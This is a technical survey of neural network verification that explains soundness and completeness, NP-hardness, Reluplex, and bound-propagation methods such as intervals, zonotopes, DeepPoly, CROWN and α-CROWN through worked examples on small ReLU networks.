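# Precision and scale in neural network verification: bound propagation, abstract interpretation and branch and bound

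## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in some region. Training does not guarantee this, because it fits the network to a finite set of examples. A network that classifies an image correctly may still give a different answer after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Testing covers more inputs, but still finitely many. Engineers once tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that when a neural network makes the decisions, even that many tests cannot rule out a fault on an untested input.

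A fast verifier computes rough bounds on what the network can output, and often cannot give an answer because the bounds are too rough. An exact verifier can always give an answer, but it may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### The network and the query

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. With $x^{(0)} = x$ for the input, each hidden layer computes

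$$z^{(i)} = W^{(i)} x^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}, \qquad x^{(i)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(i)}) = \max(0, z^{(i)}).$$

Training sets the weights $W^{(i)}$ and biases $b^{(i)}$, which stay fixed during verification. ReLU (rectified linear unit) acts on each entry separately, leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the output is $f(x) = W^{(L)} x^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}$. In a classifier, $f(x)$ holds one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

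The discussion below uses a small network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its output is their sum, which equals the absolute value $|x|$.

A verification query consists of a network $f$, a region of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$. The verifier must either prove that $f(x) \in Y$ for every $x \in X$ or find a counterexample, meaning an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. $X$ is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input coordinate, and $Y$ is usually defined by a few linear inequalities.

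Much of the literature instead asks whether a counterexample exists. In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has compared verifiers every year since 2020, the query file describes the counterexample. A tool that proves the property therefore reports "unsat", because no input satisfies the description, and a tool that finds a violation reports "sat". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out these rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance also has a time limit, so a tool may return no answer.

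The most common query is local robustness. Take an input $x_0$ that the network correctly puts in class $c$, and a radius $\varepsilon$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if

$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \bigl( f_c(x) - f_j(x) \bigr) > 0 \quad \text{for every class } j \ne c.$$

The difference in brackets is the score margin between the right class and a rival, and it must stay positive everywhere in the region. The maximum norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so every pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses small colour photographs with 3,072 input values and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. The margins are linear functions of the scores, so a verifier can append them to the network as one more layer. To prove robustness among 100 classes, it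 then has to show that 99 margins have positive lower bounds.

The formula concerns only the neighbourhood of one image and implies nothing about images outside it. A whole-domain property has no $x_0$ and covers every input the network can receive, such as every possible state of a machine that the network controls.

### Sound, complete and precise

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "proved" or "violated". Precision is how close the computed output bounds come to the true range. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the gap between the computed upper bound and the true maximum, and between the computed lower bound and the true minimum. A verifier can have any one of these qualities without the other two.

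Suppose we want to prove that the output of the $|x|$ network stays below 1.5 for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The property holds because the true maximum is 1. A simple verifier bounds each hidden neuron between 0 and 1, and so bounds their sum between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, and the verifier is sound. But the two neurons can never both equal 1, so the upper bound is twice the true maximum. The verifier is therefore imprecise, and it is also incomplete because it returns "unknown" for a property that holds.

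Now take a tool that tries a thousand random inputs and prints "proved" if none of them breaks the condition. It always answers, so it is complete in the sense above. It computes no bounds, and its "proved" is worthless as a proof. (Researchers who call a verifier complete nearly always mean that it is sound as well.)

A third tool might also sample a thousand inputs, but report the smallest and largest outputs it found. For the $|x|$ network, these would typically be within a few thousandths of 0 and 1, much closer to the true range than the interval from 0 to 2. But the sampled range lies inside the true range, so the tool can miss the extreme value that violates a property. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, uses this approach with a much better search. Its developer describes its "unsat" answers as "high-confidence but unsound", and it returns "unknown" when its analysis is inconclusive.

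Sampling and searching of this kind are forms of attack, which is distinct from proof. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most reduces the margin and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. If the attack finds a counterexample, the query is settled, and anyone can check the result by running the network on that input. If it finds none, one may still exist. For this reason, one VNN-COMP benchmark, SoundnessBench, includes planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has trouble finding, to expose verifiers that wrongly report "proved". Many verifiers run an attack first, since it takes little compute, and start on a proof only when the attack fails.

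### Stable and unstable neurons

If a network contained no ReLUs, every query in this form would be easy, because a composition of linear layers is itself linear. The difficulty that ReLUs add depends on the region. Suppose the input $z$ to some neuron lies between $l$ and $u$ over the region. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron passes $z$ through unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, meaning it behaves linearly throughout the region. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, meaning it is on for some inputs and off for others.

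If each unstable neuron is fixed as "on" or "off", the network computes a linear function plus a constant on the part of the region where the signs match those choices. Searching that part for a counterexample is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. With $k$ unstable neurons there are $2^k$ combinations of choices, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for $k = 300$.

The number is an upper limit. Both neurons of the $|x|$ network are unstable between $-1$ and $1$, which gives four combinations, but only two of them occur on more than a single point. In practice a verifier computes only bounds on $l$ and $u$, not their exact values, and loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable. Precision therefore affects how many cases the verifier has to consider as well as how sharp its final answer is. The VNN-COMP benchmark Relusplitter makes properties harder to verify by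 rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. As with other NP-complete problems, such as scheduling and Boolean satisfiability, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would lead to one for all the others.

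The result is correct, but the original proof had a mistake in each half, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a bad input and running the network on it, but they did not show that the guessed numbers would have polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on/off state of each neuron and solve the resulting linear program, which standard theory guarantees has a solution of polynomial length if it has one at all. Their argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant.

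The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, by turning formulas into networks. Take three true-or-false variables and the formula

$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3).$$

It asks for an assignment in which at least one of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ is true, and in which $x_1$ is false or $x_2$ is true or $x_3$ is false. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and give each bracket a neuron that outputs 1 when the bracket is false and 0 when it is true:

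$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1).$$

The first output of the network is $y_1 = 1 - h_1 - h_2$, which equals 1 exactly when both brackets are true. For example, the assignment $(0,1,0)$ gives $y_1 = 1$, while $(1,0,1)$ makes the second bracket false and gives $y_1 = 0$.

A network also accepts fractions, and fractions cheat. Setting every variable to ½ switches off the neuron of every three-variable bracket, so that even a formula with no solution would appear to have one. The network therefore needs a second output that detects fractions:

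$$y_2 = \sum_i \bigl( x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1) \bigr).$$

Each term is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive when $x_i$ is between them. The verifier must now prove that no input in the box $[0,1]^3$ gives both $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. Counterexamples are exactly the solutions of the formula, so proving that none exists proves that the formula has no solution. The network is hardly larger than the formula, so a verifier that was sound, complete and always fast would solve every satisfiability problem fast.

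This version of the encoding comes from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025). The 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues went wrong in the fraction detector, because the expression they used accepts every number between 0 and 1. VNN-COMP uses the encoding in its SAT ReLU benchmark, which has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas of up to 100 variables. The right answer to each formula is known in advance, so they are useful for finding bugs in verifiers.

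Sälzer and Lange went on to show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also hard for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

### What hardness means for trained networks

NP-completeness rules out a verifier that is sound and complete and runs in polynomial time on every query, unless P equals NP. This is a worst-case result, and networks in practice are not trained to encode satisfiability problems.

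Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that exact verification can remain hard even after a little random noise breaks any exact coincidences among the weights. He adds independent noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias of networks whose weights lie between $-1$ and $1$. No sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on all the resulting networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few theorists expect. However, an adversary still designs the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Fast algorithms may still exist where few neurons are unstable, where the number of inputs is fixed, or where training has left wide margins.

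A small number of inputs makes a query easier in practice, although the theory gives no general guarantee. Soltanalian also examined networks with three inputs and a single layer of 32 ReLUs. That allows about four billion on/off combinations, but checking 8,436 points was enough to find the exact maximum, because 32 planes cut a three-dimensional box into comparatively few pieces. This advantage can disappear in deeper networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-hardness for a problem in which the whole input is one number, with a truth value stored in each of its base-4 digits. However, the construction relies on unlimited precision, and a 32-bit number has room for only about a dozen such digits. Manino and colleagues could run real one-input networks on every 32-bit value in the interval they cared about.

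Ladner and colleagues report results for 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It ran out of time on 2,994 queries, or 5%, and the rate for individual networks ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%. Most of the queries were nowhere near the worst case, but some could not be resolved within the limit even though the networks had been trained in a way that favours verification.

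### Reluplex, the exact starting point

Before 2017, verifiers designed for neural networks had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a table of linear equations and adjusts the variables one at a time until all lie within their limits. Reluplex gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. It temporarily allows the two values to be inconsistent with the ReLU function, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only when that neuron has needed five repairs.

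Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the $|x|$ network above by searching for an input between 0 and 1 whose output is between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5 and finds that the first neuron no longer matches its input. It corrects the mismatch and arrives at $x = 0.5$ without any splits.

The main test of Reluplex used networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, prototypes for the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi finished three, and no general-purpose logic solver finished more than two. Harder properties took far longer. Proving one on 41 networks took about 110 hours in total, and attempts on four more networks timed out. VNN-COMP 2026 allowed 116 seconds for each query on the same networks.

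Reluplex could take much longer to verify a larger region. Around one test input, it proved local robustness in six seconds at a radius of 0.01 but needed about four hours at a radius of 0.1. Katz and colleagues proved the method sound and complete, but warned that their program could not guarantee soundness because it used rounded arithmetic for speed. They also found that after splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often fixed all the others as on or off without further splitting.

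## Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Reluplex is slow because it works out exactly what each ReLU neuron can do. Most faster verifiers instead use bound propagation, which starts with the limits on the inputs and computes bounds through the network one layer at a time. As with the simple verifier for the $|x|$ network, the final range may be too wide to settle the query.

How wide the final range comes out depends mostly on how the verifier represents sets of values along the way. A small network is enough to show the differences. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-1$ and $1$, and computes

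$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) use a longer version of this network in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, which introduced the DeepPoly verifier. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ range from $-2$ to $2$, so both neurons are unstable. The true range of $y$ is from 0 to 2. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both positive, $y$ equals $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, $y$ equals its value, and if neither is positive, $y$ is 0.

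### Abstract interpretation

Bound propagation is a case of abstract interpretation, a theory that computer scientists developed for proving facts about ordinary programs. A program can usually receive far too many inputs to run one by one. An analyser therefore picks a family of shapes, called an abstract domain, that a computer can store as a short list of numbers. It covers the set of possible inputs with one shape from the family. For each step of the program it then applies a rule that turns one shape into another, and the new shape must contain every value that the step can produce from values in the old one. If $g$ is the step and $g^{\#}$ is the rule, the requirement for every shape $A$ is

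$$g(A) \subseteq g^{\#}(A).$$

If every rule meets this requirement, any chain of them does too. A developer can therefore build a sound verifier by checking the rules for linear layers and ReLUs once each, then applying them to networks of any depth.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied the theory to image classifiers and used four points to explain the choice of shape: $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$. Say a layer computes $2x_1 - x_2$ from each point, and we want to prove that the result is never below $-2$. The actual results are $-1$, $1$, $-1$ and $2$, so the property holds. The smallest box around the points also contains the corner $(0,3)$, where the result is $-3$, so the proof fails. A zonotope, a symmetric shape with slanted sides, gives a minimum of exactly $-2$, which is just enough for a proof. A general polyhedron can include the constraint $x_2 \le 2x_1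 + 1$, which gives the true minimum of $-1$.

General polyhedra are the most precise of these shapes, but the number of inequalities needed to describe them can grow exponentially during the analysis. Singh and colleagues consider them infeasible for networks with thousands of neurons, and practical verifiers use simpler shapes.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) represents a set of values as a box, with one lower and one upper limit for each neuron. Write $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ for the limits on the inputs to a layer, $W^+$ for its weight matrix with the negative entries set to zero, and $W^-$ for the matrix with the positive entries set to zero. The limits after the linear part of the layer are

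$$\underline{z} = W^+ \underline{x} + W^- \overline{x} + b, \qquad \overline{z} = W^+ \overline{x} + W^- \underline{x} + b.$$

A negative weight swaps the limits, because the smallest output then comes from the largest input. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its rule only needs the two end points:

$$z \in [l, u] \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \in [\max(0,l), \max(0,u)].$$

In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both get the interval $[-2,2]$, so each ReLU gets $[0,2]$ and their sum gets $[0,4]$. As in the $|x|$ network, the upper bound is twice the true maximum because the two ReLUs never reach their maxima at the same input. A box cannot represent that they depend on the same inputs.

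This error can build up even when there are no ReLUs. Suppose the outputs $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ go directly into another layer that again takes a sum and a difference. The results are $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, which lie between $-2$ and $2$, but IBP gives $-4$ to $4$. After ten such layers, the IBP intervals are 32 times too wide.

The advantage of IBP is its speed. A network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons has about $Ln^2$ weights, and IBP uses each of them about twice, so bounding all outputs over a region takes roughly as much computation as running the network on two inputs. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledge that the bounds can be "quite weak for general networks". They made IBP useful by training networks to keep its bounds tight. For a network trained in the ordinary way, IBP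 is mostly a quick first pass.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of the dependence that a box loses. It writes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, known as noise symbols, each of which lies between $-1$ and $1$:

$$\hat{z} = c_0 + c_1 \epsilon_1 + c_2 \epsilon_2 + \dots + c_p \epsilon_p, \qquad \epsilon_i \in [-1, 1].$$

The range of $\hat{z}$ is $c_0 \pm (|c_1| + \dots + |c_p|)$. In the example, the inputs are $x_1 = \epsilon_1$ and $x_2 = \epsilon_2$, which gives $z_1 = \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$ and $z_2 = \epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2$. Adding these gives $2\epsilon_1$ because the $\epsilon_2$ terms cancel. Zonotopes are exact through any number of linear layers, so they lose no precision on the ten-layer stack on which IBP failed.

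ReLUs are harder, since cutting a zonotope at zero and flattening one part usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope. AI2 handled each unstable neuron by splitting the zonotope into a part with $z \ge 0$ and a part with $z < 0$, applying the ReLU to each, and covering both results with a new zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, judged this slow and imprecise. Their verifier, DeepZ, replaces the split with a formula. For an unstable neuron with bounds $l < 0 < u$ it sets

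$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{z}) \;\to\; \lambda \hat{z} + \mu + \mu\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

The formula, which only unstable neurons need, comes from drawing two parallel lines of slope $\lambda$ around the graph of the ReLU. The upper line passes through the end points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, and the lower one passes through the origin. The ReLU lies between them for every $z$ from $l$ to $u$. The term $\lambda\hat{z} + \mu$ follows the middle of the strip, and the new noise symbol covers its width. Other slopes also give valid strips, but this one gives the smallest area, $-ul$.

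Both neurons in the example have $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $\mu = \tfrac12$. The sum is

$$y = \tfrac12(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\epsilon_3 + \tfrac12(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\epsilon_4 = 1 + \epsilon_1 + \tfrac12\epsilon_3 + \tfrac12\epsilon_4,$$

which ranges from $-1$ to $3$. The upper bound has dropped from 4 to 3 because $\epsilon_2$ cancels. The lower bound is worse than the one from IBP, and is plainly impossible for a sum of two ReLUs. Since both results are sound, a verifier may compute both and keep the better limit on each side, in this case $[0,3]$.

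The running time depends on how many neurons are unstable, because each one adds a noise symbol that every later layer must process. With $p$ symbols, a linear layer takes about $n^2 p$ operations. If nearly all neurons are unstable, $p$ grows by about $n$ per layer and the total over $L$ layers is on the order of $L^2 n^3$, but it is much lower when most neurons are stable. On one convolutional network with 34,688 hidden units, DeepZ took 5 seconds per image at radius 0.1 and 17 seconds at radius 0.3, where more neurons were unstable.

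AI2 had already shown that approximate methods could handle much larger networks than Reluplex could. Gehr and colleagues tested it on convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons. On networks with 1,200 or more neurons, it finished in minutes on properties that took Reluplex hours. However, the tests used unusual input regions, in which only pixels that were already bright could change, and they could only become brighter. For one image of the digit 8, this left 84 of the 784 pixels free to change. AI2 proved substantially more of these properties with zonotopes than with boxes, and more still with small collections of zonotopes.

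### Linear bounds and back-substitution

DeepPoly and CROWN, a verifier that appeared at almost the same time, give every neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of neurons in earlier layers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For an unstable ReLU with bounds $l < 0 < u$, both use

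$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line is the chord from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$, as in DeepZ. It is the tightest possible straight upper bound because it touches the ReLU at both ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin with a free slope $\alpha$. Slope 0 fits the flat half of the ReLU exactly, and slope 1 fits the rising half.

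A verifier could keep both of these lower lines and describe the triangle around the ReLU exactly. But a sum of $p$ neurons with two lower lines each has $2^p$ possible lower bounds, one for every combination of lines. DeepPoly avoids this by keeping only one lower line per neuron.

To turn the lines into numbers, the verifier works backwards from the quantity it wants to bound, a procedure called back-substitution. Here is the upper bound on $y$ in the example:

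1. Start with the expression $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$.
2. Both coefficients are positive, so replace each ReLU with its upper line. With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ the line is $\tfrac12 z + 1$, which gives $y \le \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 + 2$.
3. Replace $z_1$ and $z_2$ with their definitions. The $x_2$ terms cancel, leaving $y \le x_1 + 2$.
4. Only inputs remain, so put in their limits. The largest value of $x_1$ is 1, and therefore $y \le 3$.

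For the lower bound, the verifier uses the lower lines. With slope 0 they give $y \ge 0$, so the output interval is $[0,3]$. With slope 1 they give $y \ge z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$, which can be as low as $-2$, so the interval is $[-2,3]$. With slope $\tfrac12$ for both neurons they give $y \ge x_1 \ge -1$, so the interval is $[-1,3]$, the same as the zonotope's.

If a neuron has a negative coefficient, the lines change places. Take the difference $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. A lower bound on $d$ needs the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second. With slope 0 this gives

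$$d \ge 0 - \left(\tfrac12 z_2 + 1\right) = -\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - 1 \ge -2,$$

which is the true minimum. In a deeper network the verifier repeats the substitution at each layer, checking the sign of every coefficient as it goes. The last step is always simple. A linear function $w \cdot x + c$ over all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$ in each coordinate has its minimum at $w \cdot x_0 + c - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

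The point at which the verifier substitutes numeric bounds for variables greatly affects what it can prove. Singh and colleagues extend the network with two more neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d)$, and two class scores, $s_1 = h_1 + h_2 + 1$ and $s_2 = h_2$. They want to prove that $s_1$ is always larger than $s_2$. DeepPoly bounds $s_1$ between 1 and 5.5 and $s_2$ between 0 and 2, but these ranges overlap, so they don't prove the property. Back-substituting the difference $s_1 - s_2$ as one expression cancels $h_2$ before any numeric bounds are substituted. This leaves $h_1 + 1$, which DeepPoly bounds between 1 and 4, so the difference is always positive and the property holds.

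The upper and lower lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so a verifier needs bounds on every neuron before it can draw them. It therefore back-substitutes layer by layer, from the second layer to the output. Loose bounds in an early layer give poor lines for that layer and can also make later neurons look unstable. In the example, slope 0 gives $y \ge 0$, so the ReLU that computes $h_1$ is stable, but slope 1 gives only $y \ge -2$, which makes the same ReLU look unstable.

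### Where DeepPoly and CROWN differ

DeepPoly came from abstract interpretation and followed AI2 and DeepZ. CROWN came from machine-learning work on the smallest change that can fool a classifier. It generalised Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, $u/(u-l)$. Singh and colleagues found that Fast-Lin has the same precision as DeepZ on ordinary feed-forward ReLU networks.

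Both verifiers choose the lower slope that minimises the area between the two lines. The area is $\tfrac12 u(u-l)$ with slope 0 and $\tfrac12(-l)(u-l)$ with slope 1, so they use slope 1 when $u > -l$ and slope 0 when $u < -l$. For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the area is 6 with slope 0 and 2 with slope 1, compared with 3 for the DeepZ strip.

The published rules differ only when the areas are equal ($u = -l$), where DeepPoly takes slope 0 and CROWN takes slope 1. Otherwise, in exact arithmetic, the two methods compute the same bounds for a ReLU network. A tie is unlikely with trained weights, but it occurs at both neurons of the example, so DeepPoly gets $[0,3]$ and CROWN's rule gives $[-2,3]$. In the extended network, CROWN's rule gives $s_1 - s_2 \ge -1$, which leaves the property undecided. Since the two slopes give equal areas but different final bounds, area is only a rough guide to which line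 will give the better final bound.

The treatment of rounding is a more important difference in practice. Computers store most real numbers only approximately, and a tiny error in the wrong direction can make a bound invalid. DeepPoly and DeepZ replace each coefficient with a small interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up, so that the result stays sound for floating-point networks. Zhang and colleagues state their theorems for real numbers and compute the bounds with ordinary NumPy operations, which don't protect against rounding errors.

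CROWN and DeepPoly also differed in scope at first. CROWN accepted boxes and regions defined by other measures of distance, and could use quadratic curves instead of straight lines. DeepPoly had rules for convolutional and max-pooling layers. Both handled the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, but used different lines to bound them.

### The first experiments

Both papers used the standard image datasets MNIST, which contains greyscale handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

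For each of 100 test images, Zhang and colleagues picked one wrong class at random and searched for the largest radius $\varepsilon$ at which CROWN could prove that the network would not choose that class. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.00997 in 3.6 seconds per image, while Fast-Lin certified 0.00823 in 1.5 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified 0.00169 in 17 seconds and Fast-Lin 0.00134 in 9 seconds. On the largest network, which had six layers of 2,048 neurons, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.00114 in 49 seconds, using one processor thread.

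These were large networks for 2018, but the radii are tiny. A radius of 0.00169 is less than half of one step on the usual brightness scale. The test was also easier than a test of full local robustness, because it covered only one wrong class per image.

Singh and colleagues instead fixed the radius. They took the first 100 images of each test set, dropped the misclassified ones, and counted how many of the rest DeepPoly could prove robust. On an MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units, DeepPoly proved 69% robust at radius 0.01, compared with 46% for DeepZ. On one with 4,106 hidden units, the figures were 79% and 58%. The gap was sometimes much wider for smooth activation functions. On a tanh network at radius 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% robust and DeepZ proved 1%. DeepPoly was also faster than DeepZ on the fully connected networks.

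The largest networks were convolutional, and their developers had trained them with DiffAI, a method that makes proofs easier. The results on these networks were closer:

| Network | Hidden units | Radius | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
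| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly was several times slower here because each neuron in a convolutional layer uses only a few inputs, and zonotopes make better use of this. At radius 0.2, DeepZ proved slightly more images robust, although its relaxation has a larger area at almost every unstable neuron. Training apparently mattered more than the choice between these two domains. The MNIST network with 34,688 hidden units is nearly twenty times as large as the one with 1,810, yet DeepPoly proved more images robust on it at a radius ten times as large.

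The percentages are lower bounds on the networks' robustness, because the networks may also be robust on some of the images that DeepPoly failed to verify.

Singh and colleagues also proved that one network recognised a particular image of the digit 3 after any change of up to 0.001 to each pixel, followed by any rotation from $-45$ to $65$ degrees. Analysing the whole range at once failed, so they divided it into 220 slices of half a degree, an early use of splitting. The proof took about eight minutes.

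### The cost, GPUs and auto_LiRPA

Back-substituting one neuron through up to $L$ layers takes about $Ln^2$ operations, because each layer requires multiplying a list of $n$ coefficients by an $n \times n$ matrix. Bounding all of the roughly $Ln$ neurons therefore takes on the order of $L^2 n^3$ operations. Zhang and colleagues give the same formula for CROWN. For their network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, $Ln^2$ is about 7 million and $L^2 n^3$ is about 53 billion. These counts are approximate, but they show why IBP is still attractive when a rough answer is enough.

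DeepPoly can also stop the substitution at an intermediate layer and use the numerical bounds it has already stored there, or use full back-substitution only for selected neurons. In the example, stopping at the two ReLUs gives an upper bound of $2 + 2 = 4$, the same as IBP. Going back one more layer gives 3.

Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly. The verifier can also bound all neurons in a layer at once, because their bounds don't depend on one another. GPUPoly, described in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021), used this to match DeepPoly's precision at much higher speed on most networks, but not on those trained with projected gradient descent. Doubling a network's width still multiplies the work by about eight, but GPUs let verifiers use full back-substitution on networks where it had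 been too slow, and repeat it many times on smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues derived CROWN for a plain chain of layers, so anyone with a different kind of network had to work out the bounds again. The software library auto_LiRPA automates this work. It treats a network as a graph of basic operations, such as additions, matrix products and activation functions, and combines the linear bounding rules for each operation. (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis, where a relaxation is a simpler set that contains every value a neuron can take.) According to Ladner and colleagues, the library supports convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as well as Transformers, the architecture behind language models. The bounds it computes for these networks are sound, but they may be too loose to prove anything useful.

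auto_LiRPA runs on PyTorch, a common framework for training neural networks, and α,β-CROWN is built on it. PyTorch can compute how a result changes when any of the numbers behind it changes. Training uses this to adjust weights, and a verifier can use it to adjust the slopes of its lower lines.

### α-CROWN

DeepPoly and CROWN choose each lower slope from the bounds of that one neuron, without considering what the rest of the network does with its output. This can be a poor choice. Suppose a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \tfrac12 z_1$, which equals $\tfrac12|z_1|$ and is never negative. The lower line gives

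$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \tfrac12 z_1 \;\ge\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right) z_1 \;\ge\; -2\left|\alpha - \tfrac12\right|.$$

A slope of 0 or 1 gives a bound of $-1$, while a slope of $\tfrac12$ gives 0, the true minimum. Neither DeepPoly nor CROWN would use this slope, because both set it to either 0 or 1.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. It computes the lower bound on the output, finds out how the bound would change with each slope, and moves every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, α-CROWN puts it back at the nearest end. It then computes the bound again and repeats the process. This is gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks, but the weights stay fixed and only the slopes move.

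For the output $y$ of the example, let the two neurons have slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Back-substitution gives

$$y \;\ge\; (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)x_1 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)x_2 \;\ge\; -2\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2).$$

CROWN sets both slopes to 1, which gives a bound of $-2$. Lowering both slopes by 0.25 raises the bound to $-1.5$. After four such steps, both slopes are 0 and the bound is 0, the true minimum. In the extended network, this bound is enough to prove the property that CROWN's fixed rule left undecided.

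The optimisation cannot make the verifier unsound, because every slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. If $z \ge 0$, then $\alpha z \le z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, since $\alpha \le 1$. If $z < 0$, then $\alpha z \le 0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, since $\alpha \ge 0$. The search can therefore stop after any number of steps, or settle on slopes far from the best, and the bound is still correct, apart from rounding. Slopes outside this range are unsafe, since a slope of 1.2 puts the line above the ReLU for positive $z$, and a slope of $-0.1$ does so for negative $z$.

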